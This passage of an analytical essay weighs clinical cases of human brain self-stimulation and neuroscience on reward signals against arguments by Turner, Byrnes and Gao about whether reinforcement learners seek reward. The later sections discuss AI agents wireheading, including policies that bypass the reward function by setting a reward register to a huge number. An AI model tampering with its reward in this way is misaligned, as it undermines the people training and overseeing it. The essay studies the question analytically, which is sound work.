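The individual cases offer little support for restraint, and much of the belief in it goes back to one remark by Heath. Hooper and Teresi asked him whether human beings were as compulsive as the rats in Olds's laboratory that stimulated themselves until they passed out. He said no: "People don't self-stimulate constantly -- as long as they're feeling good." He added that the stimulation triggers a big response only in people who are depressed, and that a person's experience, memories and surroundings all affect how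 they respond to pleasure. He also rejected a prediction by Timothy Leary, the psychologist known for promoting LSD, that young people would soon demand septal electrodes.

Heath had probably watched more patients stimulate themselves than almost anyone else, so his impression deserves some weight. But he gave no counts, and he was speaking in general terms, long after he had published the cases. He also limited the claim to people who feel good. Most of his patients had entered the programme because they felt terrible, and he didn't implant electrodes in healthy volunteers. He may have meant that patients pressed less on their better days, or once the current had lifted their mood. Both readings are narrower than the claim that people in general use such a button sparingly.

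The remark is also consistent with B-19's behavior. He was severely depressed, so Heath's rule would predict his pressing. The rule therefore can't justify dismissing him as an exception. On Heath's account, anyone as depressed as he was might do the same.

In a forum discussion of wireheading, one commenter told a stronger version of the story, in which psychologists gave people electrodes and a button for about a week. According to the commenter, everyone pressed the button at least a few times and liked it, but they all went about their lives with their usual motivation. The commenter wrote that only one man pressed it more than ten times a day, and that he was trying to use the stimulation for conditioning.

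When another reader asked for a reference, the commenter offered the passage from Hooper and Teresi as the best available, but remembered reading a different version years earlier that said more about the other subjects. The passage mentions a device worn on the belt, with three or four buttons and a counter for each site, but it doesn't mention ten presses a day, a week-long trial, or the other patients carrying on as usual.

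The story looks like a blend of real cases. The man who used the button for conditioning is clearly B-19, because Heath had him press it while watching heterosexual films. "More than ten times a day" greatly understates his use, since his lowest recorded session had 900 presses. The portable counter resembles the one that the man with narcolepsy had for seventeen weeks. An earlier article with real numbers for the other subjects may exist, and it could change this assessment considerably. Until one is found, the figure of ten presses a day should not count as evidence.

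Delgado offers better support. He mentions that some mental patients received portable stimulators and used them to treat their own depressive states, "with apparent clinical success". These patients could press when they liked and seem to have used the current much as people use a painkiller. He doesn't say how many patients there were or how often they pressed, but this is at least a researcher's first-hand description of people living with such a device without obvious trouble.

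Delgado also describes 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, whose results suggest that many people might press a button only occasionally because the pleasure is usually mild. Their physicians tested 643 electrode contacts. At 360 of them, the patients became relaxed or a little sleepy and felt well. At 31, they were in a definitely good mood and sometimes wanted more. At only 8, about one in eighty, they became euphoric, laughed out loud and wanted more. At another 3, they said they were completely satisfied and wanted no further stimulation for a while. About 200 contacts produced anxiety, sadness or other unpleasant reactions, and the rest had mixed effects.

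The physicians held the switch in these tests, so the numbers don't measure restraint directly, but they do show how much the effect of stimulation depends on the electrode's position. Someone with a button wired to one of the 360 mildly relaxing contacts might press it a few times and then forget about it. Someone with one of the 8 euphoric contacts could behave very differently. If most patients with buttons had mild contacts, many of them may have pressed rarely without having to resist an urge.

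### How far to trust the Tulane reports

Baumeister recounts that the professional and popular press praised Heath's work, with few exceptions, for almost twenty years. Sharp public criticism began in the early 1970s. Much of it was about ethics, and some of the ethical problems also make the evidence less reliable.

B-19 was in police custody when he agreed to have holes drilled in his skull, so he had good reasons to tell his doctors what they hoped to hear. This matters most for his reports of pleasure and his new interest in women, since Heath wanted to find both. Heath said that B-19 remained heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman. But Hooper and Teresi say the change was temporary, and Scientific American mentions a later review that casts doubt on Heath's claim.

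The case also became famous because Heath arranged for B-19 to meet a prostitute in the hospital and recorded his brain waves during the encounter. Hooper and Teresi say the state attorney general approved it. Heath's biographer, the science writer and neurobiologist Lone Frank, says in a History News Network interview, *Was a Tulane Psychiatrist Described by Some as a Monster a Victim of Presentism?*, that the district attorney in New Orleans approved it and even offered to find the woman. This disagreement doesn't affect the press counts, but it shows how carelessly people have retold the story.

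Elliot Valenstein, the neuropsychologist whose rat pressed a lever for 20 days, accused Heath of lacking controls and of reading what he wanted into the data. Frank reports that the former colleagues she interviewed agreed Heath was not a great scientist, but thought him a humane doctor trying to help people others had given up on. She defends him by the standards of his time and adds that much of today's brain stimulation research has too few controls too. That may be fair to Heath as a person, but it doesn't make his results more reliable. Outsiders also had little chance to check them, because Tulane restricted access to his records and films for years. In 2005 it refused to let Scientific American's writer see the films, though Frank eventually saw them while working on her book.

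Some parts of the B-19 report are less doubtful than others. According to Hooper and Teresi, the stimulators counted the presses automatically, so the totals depend less on Heath's judgement than his descriptions of B-19's mood do. The protests are also fairly believable, because a prisoner who wanted to please his doctors would have handed the unit back politely when asked.

Heath's enthusiasm probably biased the record towards heavy use. He wanted to show that septal stimulation gives intense pleasure, so he had more reason to write up a patient who pressed 1,500 times than one who pressed twice. There may well have been restrained patients whom he never wrote up. They would support the premise, but we can't count them as evidence without a record that they existed.

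### The woman with the dial

The most detailed case of compulsive self-stimulation comes from outside Tulane. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode for chronic pain in her right thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. The electrode was in the nucleus ventralis posterolateralis, a part of the thalamus that handles touch and pain.

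Soon after the operation, she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations, according to the case report, which Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* quotes at length. The effect was strongest when she ran the stimulator continuously at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. It aroused her but did not bring her to orgasm. She controlled the strength with a dial, so there is no count of presses. A count would mean little anyway, because the current could stay on while she did nothing.

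When her use was at its worst, she stimulated herself throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used on the dial. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current, despite several episodes of a racing heartbeat. Over the last two years covered by the report, she had frequent anxiety attacks, periods of compulsive water drinking, and a feeling of detachment from herself. She became almost completely inactive.

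The physical effects of the current would have put many people off. When Portenoy and colleagues tested the patient during stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and lost sensation, and her verbal abilities got worse, though her visual and spatial abilities improved. Her stress hormones also rose. The researchers concluded that deep brain stimulation can be addictive.

At times she asked others to limit her access to the stimulator, and each time she demanded it back after a short break. No other patient came as close to behaving as Turner's argument about protecting other goals would lead us to expect. She seems to have understood that the current was taking over her life, and part of her wanted to prevent it, but she still lost control. Her case shows that having a reason to avoid the current may not be enough once the stimulation has had time to affect a person. It doesn't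 refute Turner, since she did have such a reason.

Her case is also important because she had the dial for years, while B-19 had only a few supervised sessions. If people simply became restrained once the novelty wore off, she had more than enough time to do so.

One woman's case can't show how common this is. Physicians publish a case because it is unusual, and hardly anyone would publish a report on a pain patient who used her stimulator only for pain.

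### Later implants

Deep brain stimulation has since become an established treatment for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and researchers are testing it for psychiatric conditions. The many people who live with these implants provide little evidence about restraint, because they seldom have anything like Heath's buttons to control the dose themselves. Instead, as Koivuniemi and Otto explain, specially trained neurologists set the current and watch how the patient responds. For most conditions, the surgeon is also trying to steady the patient's movements rather than find a rewarding site.

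Doctors have sometimes accidentally found a site where stimulation feels good, for instance around the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem that helps regulate alertness. Patients have described feeling cheerful, alert, comfortable or satisfied. Some of those who could control the current used it all day or at its maximum strength, and in a few instances they stimulated themselves until they had convulsions. Several of these alarming reports may describe the same person, the woman with the thalamic electrode.

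Mind Hacks mentions a milder example from a 2005 report. A man with Parkinson's disease had an electrode in his right subthalamic nucleus, a common target for treating the disease. He discovered that switching the device on and off gave him a morphine-like sensation, and he became quite fond of it. We can't infer from his fondness how often he did this, so his case is weak evidence about restraint.

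*Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 people who had the treatment. Seven had gone through about two days of unusually high energy and spirits after a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most of the seven enjoyed this phase and wished it would last longer, but two thought it was a bit too much. This is modest evidence for a kind of restraint, since at least some people find that a pleasant effect of stimulation can go too far. However, they were describing a passing mood, and they had no button with which to stimulate themselves.

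### How general was the restraint?

Putting the cases side by side makes it easier to see how few of them bear on the premise at all.

| Patient | Electrode site | Access | Reported use | Restrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 35 with schizophrenia | Eight structures, including the septal area | Lever and button in an experiment; researchers changed the wiring | Pressing responded to the current; no count in Koivuniemi and Otto | Unclear |
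| Man with narcolepsy | Several points, including the septal area | Own stimulator with a counter for seventeen weeks | Septal button used most; no total in Delgado | Possibly |
| Patient with psychomotor epilepsy | Septal area | Own control; duration unknown | Highest rate at the septal button; no total in Delgado | Unclear |
| B-19, man of 24 with depression and epilepsy | Several regions, including the septal area | Limited sessions of about three hours | 900, 1,200 and 1,500 presses; staff took the unit away | No |
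| Woman of 48 with chronic pain | Right thalamus | Own dial for years | All day at its worst; tampered to raise the current | No |
| Man with Parkinson's disease | Right subthalamic nucleus | Could switch the device on and off | Fond of the effect; frequency unknown | Unclear |

None of the six patients combines free access, a low stimulation count and a clear decision to stop. The man with narcolepsy comes closest, and he would be a good example of restraint if his count turned out to be low.

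The published cases also don't show that compulsion is the normal human response. Suppose doctors gave buttons to ten patients, and eight pressed moderately while two pressed all day. If the doctors wrote up both heavy users but only two of the other eight, readers would see two compulsive patients and two moderate ones, and would guess that half of all patients lose control, when the true figure is a fifth. We don't know how selective the real doctors were, so we can't use the published cases to estimate how common either compulsion or restraint is.

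Some patients probably used their stimulators moderately, if Heath's impression and Delgado's remark about self-treatment are roughly right. At least two did not, and other people had to set limits for them. Nobody described the apparently moderate patients in detail, so their restraint is a plausible guess, and an argument can't treat restraint as an established general fact.

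## Did the stimulation deliver what learning theory calls reward?

A patient who leaves the button alone supports Turner's view only if the button delivered reward in his sense, the learning signal. When a patient smiles and presses again after septal stimulation, the physician can't tell whether the current produced that signal, affected some other part of the learning process, or just caused a pleasant warmth.

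### What the current might have supplied

Suppose the office worker has an electrode in her brain and a button that controls it. If the current supplies the reward signal, each press has the same effect on her learning as a bite of pizza. The reward she predicts from pressing rises until it matches the reward she gets, and the button is then one good thing among others. She presses more when the current is stronger, weighs pressing against eating lunch, and gives up soon after somebody cuts the wire.

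The current might instead supply the prediction error. Every press would then come out better than expected, however much reward she already expected. Her forecast of the reward from pressing would keep rising, making the button more attractive relative to everything else. Eventually, she should find weak and strong currents equally attractive, because both will have raised the forecast as high as her brain allows. Someone who wanted reward and understood this wiring would have no reason to press, since the current corrupts her forecasts without bringing any reward. She might still press, because her trained tendencies follow the forecasts.

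Kent Berridge's research suggests that the current could also produce wanting (the drive to obtain something) rather than liking (the pleasure of having it). The patient would then crave another press, or perhaps food or sex, but get little satisfaction from it. She would press the button in runs, and the urge might fade after an hour away from it.

Or the current might simply feel good. In that case, she would say so and press about as often as people reach for another chocolate. How much she learned from it would depend on how pleasure affects the learning signal, which Turner says he doesn't understand.

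These effects can also occur together. Electric current excites many kinds of neurons near the electrode tip. In *Brain Stimulation Reward*, Shizgal gives this as the main reason it has been so hard to identify the neurons that make stimulation rewarding.

### An error that prediction cannot cancel

The best candidate for a prediction error in the brain is a brief burst of firing in the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. *Disordered gambling* describes recordings from monkeys in which these cells at first fired when fruit juice arrived. Once the animal had learned that a picture signaled the juice, they fired at the picture and no longer at the juice. In the 1990s, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski proposed that these bursts explain self-stimulation. On their account, the current sets off a dopamine burst that acts as a false prediction error, and the rat becomes, in Shizgal's phrase, "the victim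 of a hallucination of value".

In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, turned the same idea into a model of cocaine. Leaving out his treatment of delays, he replaced the usual error with

δ = max[r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D]

where D is the surge of dopamine that the drug causes directly. The max means that the error can never fall below D, however high the forecast V(s) has become.

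Suppose each press brings an ordinary reward of 1, nothing valuable follows it, and the learner corrects a tenth of the error in its forecast each time. Without a drug, the forecast settles at 1. To make the drug's effect easy to see, let D be 0.5, much larger than the 0.025 in Redish's simulation. The first error is then 1.5, so the forecast rises by 0.15. It passes 1 at the eleventh press. After that, the error stays at 0.5, and every press adds 0.05 to the forecast without limit.

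It helps to compare this with a drug that is merely an extra reward of 0.5, which the forecast can catch up with.

| Presses | Forecast, ordinary reward of 1 | Forecast, reward of 1.5 | Forecast, reward of 1 and an error of 0.5 that never cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 50.48 |

The larger reward and the uncancelled error give exactly the same forecasts for the first ten presses, so a patient who tried a button a few times and lost interest would not have shown which of the two the button delivered.

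Redish called it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow forever, because the brain adapts to the drug. He showed that the model behaves similarly if the effect of dopamine shrinks by 1% with each dose, which keeps the values finite. In the model, users still choose a large enough alternative over the drug, though it has to be larger the more experienced they are. The model also explains why rats trained with cocaine release dopamine both at the signal for the drug and at the drug itself. With a natural reward that they fully expect, they would release it only at the signal. According to *Disordered gambling*, tests of this double response in people have given less clear results.

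### The blocking experiments

Researchers can test one prediction of Redish's model without knowing how large D is. In a standard experiment, a rat first learns that a tone predicts food, then gets the tone and a light together before the same food. The rat learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking. If cocaine always produces an error, the light should gain value even when the tone fully predicts the drug. In the worked example, the light would gain 0.05 at every pairing.

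Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this prediction in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found that blocking does occur with cocaine. This is direct evidence against the idea that cocaine produces a prediction error that learning can never cancel. Cocaine may still raise dopamine and be an unusually large reward, but the animals evidently learned to predict much of its effect.

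The result with nicotine is less clear. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* describes an experiment in which 134 rats received either nicotine through a catheter or food. The rats had ten daily sessions with one cue, then four more to test whether a second cue would gain value when the first already predicted the reward. Blocking was absent in rats that responded strongly to nicotine. Redish's error may describe some animals and some drugs, but it can't be a general rule about anything that raises dopamine.

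Rats keep choosing stronger electrical stimulation over weaker even after extensive experience, which presents a similar difficulty for the error account. If every burst of current were an error that never cancels, the rat's forecasts for weak and strong currents would eventually reach the same ceiling, and it would no longer care which it got. Shizgal points out that the account could be saved if the current reaches the dopamine neurons indirectly, through other cells, because the brain could then learn to send an inhibitory signal that cancels the burst once the rat expects it. This would fit the rats' choices, but the current would then be behaving like an ordinary reward.

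### Value without an object

In *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal suggests that an animal processes a natural reward in three ways at once: perception identifies what it is and how much there is, a timer registers how soon and how often it comes, and an evaluative system assesses its intensity. He argues that rewarding stimulation produces a meaningful signal in the evaluative system and the timer but not in perception, so a rat can tell that the lever delivers something valuable without being able to tell what it is.

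The evidence that the stimulation delivered reward in the learning-theory sense comes mostly from trade-offs. Stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle competes with sweet and salty drinks, and its value adds to theirs. This tract through the hypothalamus is where most of the self-starving rats had their electrodes. The results would be hard to explain if rats didn't value the stimulation and the drinks on a common scale. A stomach full of nutrients reduces the appeal of sugar much more than that of the current, which makes sense if the current carries no information about food.

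The strength of the effect seems to depend on the total number of times the neurons fire within a short period. A hundred neurons firing ten times each have the same effect as twenty firing fifty times each. This single quantity represents how good something is but not what it is, which makes it very close to a reward signal in reinforcement learning. Shizgal's account is therefore the best support for the premise that the current delivers reward.

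He also doubts that the animal needs to feel anything. The evaluative signal can reach awareness, and a person would then feel it as pleasure, but it can also guide behaviour without being felt. Patients could therefore have received real reward even if they had little pleasure to report.

A rat's response to stimulation also depends on what it expects. In one of Shizgal's examples, a rat gets some free current at the start of a runway and sprints to a lever at the other end that has always delivered more. After the experimenter disconnects the lever, the rat still gets the same free current, but within a few trials it sniffs around, lies down and yawns instead of running. If the current simply triggered a blind urge to run and press, the rat would have kept running.

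The free current also seems to produce some wanting. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) describes thirsty rats that could turn one way for water and the other for stimulation. Shortly after a dose of free current they chose more stimulation, but after a long delay they chose water. If something similar happens in patients, someone who has put the button down for an hour may find it easy to leave alone because the urge has worn off, which could look like self-control.

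Even at this well-studied site, nobody knows which neurons carry the reward. The current mainly excites thick, fast fibres that don't release dopamine, since the thin dopamine fibres are hard to excite electrically. Researchers long assumed that the thick fibres passed the signal on to the dopamine neurons. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* reports a test of this in rats. A drug that makes released dopamine last longer increased the rats' pursuit of both electrical stimulation and direct stimulation of the dopamine neurons, but in different ways, which shouldn't happen if the whole signal goes through the dopamine neurons. On the newer view, two separate reward signals converge further along, and an electrode can supply one without the other.

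Pallikaras and Shizgal also explain why counting presses is a poor way to measure reward. An animal can press only so fast, and its rate also depends on the effort required and on what else it could be doing. They therefore vary both the strength of the current and the time a rat must hold down the lever to earn it. The accounts of Heath's patients mention no required hold time. A button that works at every press takes almost no time or effort to use, so even heavy pressing may reflect a small reward.

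### A teaching signal that is not worth working for

*Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency* (Millard, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on eleven rats. The researchers made the rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to light, so that they could activate these cells without exciting everything around them. The rats learned that one sound came with sugar pellets and another with a second of light pulses to the brain. They also learned to press one lever for pellets and another for the light. For six of the rats, the light flashed 20 times a second, roughly the rate at which dopamine neurons fire when something unexpectedly good happens. For the other five, it flashed 50 times a second, faster than these neurons naturally fire.

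When every press delivered the light, both groups pressed for it. The experimenters then raised the requirement to an average of five presses and later ten. The rats on 20 pulses largely stopped working for the light but kept working for pellets, while the rats on 50 pulses worked about as hard for the light as for food. The sound for the faster light made rats press the lever that had earned that light, but the sound for the slower light did not.

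The slower stimulation still affected learning. Millard and colleagues used it in a blocking experiment with nine other rats, which had already learned that certain lights predicted food. The experimenters added sounds that gave no new information about the food, and after one of these sounds they stimulated the dopamine neurons at 20 pulses per second just as the food arrived. The rats learned more about that sound than about the other. They responded less to the sound if the food that followed it had since made them ill, so they had learned which food it predicted. Stimulation at the natural rate had therefore helped the rats learn to predict a specific food, though it was not much of a reward itself.

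Both rates produced about the same number of nerve impulses, but the faster pulses packed them closer together and released more dopamine downstream. Millard and colleagues conclude that fast stimulation creates an artificial sensory event, which the rat pursues as a specific reward. They don't think normal learning includes this experience, though they suggest addictive drugs might produce it.

The groups were small, and the difference between the sounds in the blocking test only just reached significance on a one-tailed test. A new group of rats also did little work for the slower stimulation, which repeated the earlier finding. If the result holds up, it is harder to infer patients' motives from how often they press. A current could closely reproduce the brain's natural teaching signal and still give a patient little reason to press, while a stronger current could keep a patient pressing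 for hours to get a sensation that natural learning never produces.

Millard's result also conflicts with Shizgal's picture in one respect. Shizgal's rats seem to know only that the lever delivers something good, while Millard's rats treated the fast stimulation as a particular thing, distinct from food. Shizgal's experiments used electrodes in a mixed bundle of fibres, and Millard's used light on dopamine neurons only. Heath's electrodes were much more like Shizgal's, but that doesn't tell us which account fits his patients.

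### Wanting without much liking

The human reports have led Berridge and Morten Kringelbach to favour the view that the stimulation produced wanting rather than liking. They begin their argument in Scientific American with facial expressions. Rats, like babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape or wipe their mouths at bitter ones, so experimenters can measure how much they like a food separately from how hard they try to get it. Mice with unusually high dopamine run faster to sweets but don't lick their lips any more than other mice. Rats without dopamine starve unless someone feeds them, yet they still lick their lips at a sweet placed in their mouths. Current in the nucleus accumbens, an area at the base of the forebrain that receives dopamine, can make a rat eat while it shakes its head as if the food were disgusting.

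Evidence from people is similar. Shizgal cites a study in which lowering dopamine production reduced drug craving without consistently reducing euphoria. Long-time users often say they still crave a drug that no longer makes them high.

Kringelbach and Berridge apply this to B-19, the depressed young man who protested when Heath's staff took his button away. They note that he never exclaimed "Oh, that feels nice!" They also say that their reviews of the literature found no patient for whom these electrodes were clearly pleasurable. They think the current made him want more current, and that his sexual arousal was another form of the same urge.

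In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath concludes that patients press at high rates for reasons other than pleasure, and wanting could be one of them. The man with narcolepsy seems to fit this explanation, since his favourite button left him aroused but frustrated. But wanting isn't the only explanation, because he also got relief from his sleepiness and may have hoped that the next press would finally satisfy him.

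Kringelbach and Berridge go too far in denying the pleasure. Both this man and B-19 reported pleasant feelings, and even if Heath's hopes influenced those reports, the lack of a spontaneous exclamation is weak evidence against them. Kringelbach and Berridge also describe a patient of their own, an amputee with pain in his missing limb, who felt deep pleasure during stimulation of his brainstem. A brain scan taken during the stimulation showed a burst of activity in a part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, where activity tracks how pleasant people find things such as chocolate milk. Stimulation can evidently produce liking, even if the classic sites mostly produce wanting.

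Wanting and learning aren't strict alternatives either. Redish thinks of wanting as learned value, because a person feels drawn to a situation whose predicted value is much higher than that of the present one. McClure, Daw and Montague discuss models in which the same dopamine prediction error both trains the value predictions and biases the current choice. In a passage quoted by the podcast Hear This Idea (2020), Berridge grants that dopamine neurons follow the prediction-error model when a reward's value comes only from new learning. He objects that wanting can also change without new learning.

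If the current triggered wanting directly, the cases are weaker evidence both for and against Turner's thesis. B-19's 1,500 presses would not show that a lifetime of reward had taught him to value reward, since the electrode itself could have created the urge. If a patient rarely pressed, the electrode might have created no urge to resist.

### How far to trust what patients said

Much of this depends on patients' descriptions of their own experience. Modern surgery allows a partial check, because some people with severe epilepsy have electrodes in their brains for a week or two so that doctors can locate the source of their seizures. Fox and Parvizi (2020), in *Fidelity of first-person reports following intracranial neuromodulation of the human brain*, examined 159 sham stimulations, in which 44 such patients received no current. The patients correctly reported no effect in 148 (93%) of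 them, and eleven patients each reported a false effect once. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* also found few placebo reports when it compared real and sham stimulation of two areas on the inner surface of the brain.

This makes it unlikely that Heath's and Delgado's patients imagined all the effects they reported. At a false-report rate of 7%, the 643 contacts Delgado described would produce about 45 imaginary effects. His patients reported mild relaxation and well-being at 360 contacts, far too many to explain this way unless they were much more suggestible than Fox and Parvizi's patients.

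Heath hoped to hear that B-19 felt pleasure, and this may have influenced what B-19 reported. Nobody had that hope for the modern patients, who were undergoing a routine medical procedure. *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022) argues that the conversation between surgeon and patient can influence what the patient experiences and how he interprets it, and can even create false memories. Sham stimulation can show whether people report feelings when no current is delivered, but not whether someone who did feel sudden arousal was right to call it pleasure, or would have called it craving if the doctor had asked a different question.

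Pantis, Togo and colleagues (2026), in *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation*, stimulated the middle of the thalamus at 50 pulses a second in 12 patients. Eleven noticed a change, mostly in emotion, in the gut or elsewhere in the body, and they often found it unpleasant. In rats too, Shizgal notes, the rewarding current has aversive side effects at many sites because it excites other neurons nearby. A patient may therefore stop pressing a button that delivers reward because it also makes him queasy.

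A better test would be to measure the learning signal itself while the patient presses the button, and researchers can already do something close to this. *Emerging insights in human brain and behavior from intracranial recordings* (Tong, 2026) reviews 15 studies of reward with electrodes inside the human brain. In one, 17 patients with Parkinson's disease played an investment game while a probe estimated their dopamine from moment to moment. Their dopamine followed a combination of the prediction error and what they would have won or lost by betting differently. In another, dopamine in the midbrain of four patients followed prediction errors during a bargaining game. The human brain thus has something like δ, though not quite the textbook quantity. However, these patients were playing for money or points, and none of the studies recorded the signal while someone pressed a button for current.

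### How good the match is at each site

Without such recordings, we have to use the electrode's location to judge how well the current matched the reward signal, and the uncertainty varies greatly between locations.

| Electrode site | Most likely effect of the current | Match with the reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| Medial forebrain bundle | Reward that animals trade against food and drink, with some wanting | Good in rats; untested in people with buttons |
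| Septal area | A mixture of reward, wanting and sexual arousal, probably with some pleasure | Plausible but uncertain |
| Delgado's 360 mildly relaxing contacts | A pleasant sensation | Probably weak |
| Brainstem site in the amputee | Pleasure, together with pain relief | Unknown |
| Right subthalamic nucleus | A morphine-like sensation | Unknown |
| Touch and pain region of the thalamus | Erotic sensation and strong wanting | Very uncertain |

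The medial forebrain bundle is the best match for what learning theory calls reward, but stimulating it has provided the least evidence about human restraint. Doctors have stimulated it in people with severe depression, some of whom improved quickly, although controlled trials haven't shown a clear advantage over sham stimulation. The current normally runs continuously in that treatment, so researchers can't observe how often patients would press a button to receive it.

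Most of the human evidence comes from the septal area. Pallikaras and Shizgal describe it as an important source of fibres for the medial forebrain bundle, so current there might well reach the same system. Rats also work for septal stimulation, though they become sated, while rats with hypothalamic electrodes often don't. So it is reasonable to think that B-19 and the man with narcolepsy received some reward in the technical sense, but it is hard to say how much of their pressing that reward explains.

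The thalamic electrode is the hardest to interpret. Stimulation clearly could sustain compulsive use in the woman who wore a sore into her fingertip, but her electrode was in a region that handles touch and pain, and no recording connects it to a learning signal. Pantis and colleagues reported mostly unpleasant effects, but they stimulated a different part of the thalamus, so their results don't settle what happened to her. She may have been seeking a sensation, as other people seek sex or a drug, and her reward signal may have responded to that sensation in the usual way. In that case, her electrode would have supplied something that brings reward, as pizza does, without acting on the reward channel itself.

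## Would a learner that did not seek reward press less?

Suppose a patient presses a button wired to his brain a few hundred times over several weeks and then leaves it in a drawer. By the argument from the patients, he does not seek reward, because a reward seeker would have kept pressing. This inference holds only if people who don't seek reward press less than people who do, and there are good reasons to doubt that. A learner that has never thought about reward can end up pressing almost all the time, and a careful planner that wants only reward may press fairly little.

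### Before and after the first press

"Declining to wirehead" can describe both an office worker who reads about electrodes and decides she doesn't want one, and a patient who has pressed the button five hundred times and decides he has had enough. These two people have very different histories of learning. Turner's observation that people usually don't wirehead is mostly about people like the office worker, while the clinical cases are all about patients who already have electrodes.

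Her refusal is easy to explain if reward merely shapes behaviour. Reward strengthens whatever led to it, and since she has never pressed such a button, nothing has strengthened pressing. Steven Byrnes says he has never taken cocaine and is sure it would give him very intense feelings, but imagining it leaves him more or less neutral. On his account, credit assignment in the brain responds strongly to taking a drug but hardly responds to hearsay about it, so reading about cocaine doesn't get people addicted.

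In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes explains why being able to work out what would follow is not enough for a planner to do without the first dose. He pictures a planner as an agent with desires, plus a little demon that edits them. The demon compares how much the agent desired something with the reward that arrived. If she desired it by 10 points and the reward was −5, the demon makes it less desirable. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses crude rules, such as adjusting the appeal of whatever she is thinking about at the time. The agent can only predict what reward a hypothetical event would bring from past rewards. She may therefore predict correctly that an electrode would produce a great deal of reward and still not want it.

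Byrnes adds a point he calls "Finders Keepers". A child learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. But the thought of candy already predicts that reward well, so there is no prediction error left to learn from, and the new fact doesn't make her want the brain signals. The rats in the blocking experiments failed to learn about a second cue for the same reason. This may be why a neuroscientist can know exactly where to place the electrode without wanting one implanted.

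Byrnes thinks that almost everyone has a weak wireheading drive, meaning that they want more reward if everything else stays the same, at least if we can roughly equate wanting reward with wanting to feel good. He distinguishes this from a strong drive, which is caring about nothing but reward. Someone with a weak drive could sensibly refuse brain surgery and still enjoy a button that a surgeon had already connected.

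The explanation of the office worker's refusal no longer applies once someone has pressed the button. If the current delivers reward, the first press brings far more of it than the brain predicted, and credit assignment makes pressing more attractive. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner accepts that the same would happen to an AI that hits its reward button while exploring. So if reward shapes behaviour as Turner describes, a patient who has pressed hundreds of times should press more than he did at first, and his restraint needs another explanation.

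### Leo Gao on people and their reward circuitry

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, described both situations in a reply to Turner. He agrees that reinforcement learning does not by default produce agents whose goal is reward, but he disagrees that wireheading is therefore unlikely.

Gao separates the policy from the algorithm that trains it. In a person, he takes the algorithm to be the reward circuitry and the policy to be the rest of the brain, which the circuitry shapes to collect more reward. He thinks people identify with the policy. You can know that an electrode would maximize your reward, but your reward circuitry, which Gao calls "pretty dumb", can't respond to the electrode until current arrives. It then rewires the rest of your brain so that you want to keep the electrode. You can usually prevent this by putting strong rewards out of reach beforehand. In Gao's view, people become addicted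 when they fail to foresee how their reward circuitry will change what they want once they try something.

Gao also argues that no policy can care about reward as such if the agent is part of the world it acts in. In a robot, for instance, code computes the reward, transistors carry out the computation, and a memory register stores the result. A policy could aim to change any of these, but it would then be pursuing a fact about the world, as a policy that wants a tidy room does. Gao imagines a policy that cares about one particular register even if nothing connects that register to training. He concludes that an agent can wirehead without having "reward" as its goal. Similarly, a patient might press because he wants the button, the current or the feeling. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns only choices.

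Gao argues that the chance of training producing wireheading depends on how powerful the algorithm is, how easily a policy can wirehead, and which kinds of policy the algorithm favours. The policies that get the most reward, of all possible policies, bypass the reward function, for example by setting the reward register to a huge number. He therefore expects sufficiently powerful algorithms to find them. He thinks people usually resist wireheading because the learning algorithm in their brains is weak compared with the policy it is training.

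A critic objected that training can only strengthen what a learner has done. When a program takes one branch, the gradient contains no information about what the other would have achieved. So if a clever agent never tries wireheading, its training algorithm gets no feedback about wireheading, however strong the algorithm is. Gao replied that an algorithm could use its own model of the world to choose which policies to try, instead of waiting for its policy to find something by chance. He imagined human reward circuitry that planned a little and steered people towards addictive things before they had realized the danger. The objection seems right about people and about ordinary policy gradient methods, where exploration depends on the current policy. Gao's reply is about a different kind of algorithm, although he could also point out that even the simple one in people sometimes gets them addicted.

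Gao's account fits the heavy users well. B-19 and the woman with the thalamic electrode had both experienced the current before they protested losing the device or demanded it back. The account does not predict that someone would press hundreds of times and remain indifferent. Gao would have to say that the current gave this patient little reward, or that the patient found a way to keep his reward circuitry from making him want the current, even after it had started to respond to the electrode.

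### A learner with no concept of reward

A small calculation shows how strongly reinforcement alone can increase pressing. In it, a learner repeatedly chooses between pressing a button, for a reward of R, and doing anything else, for a reward of 1. The learner has no model of the world and no concept of reward. Its policy is a single number, the probability p that it presses.

It is easiest to follow the log-odds of pressing, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). This is 0 when p is 50% and about −4.6 when p is 1%. Under the simplest policy gradient rule, with learning rate α, each press raises z by αR(1 − p) and each other choice lowers it by αp. The learner presses with probability p, so the expected change is

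Δz = p × αR(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αp = αp(1 − p)(R − 1)

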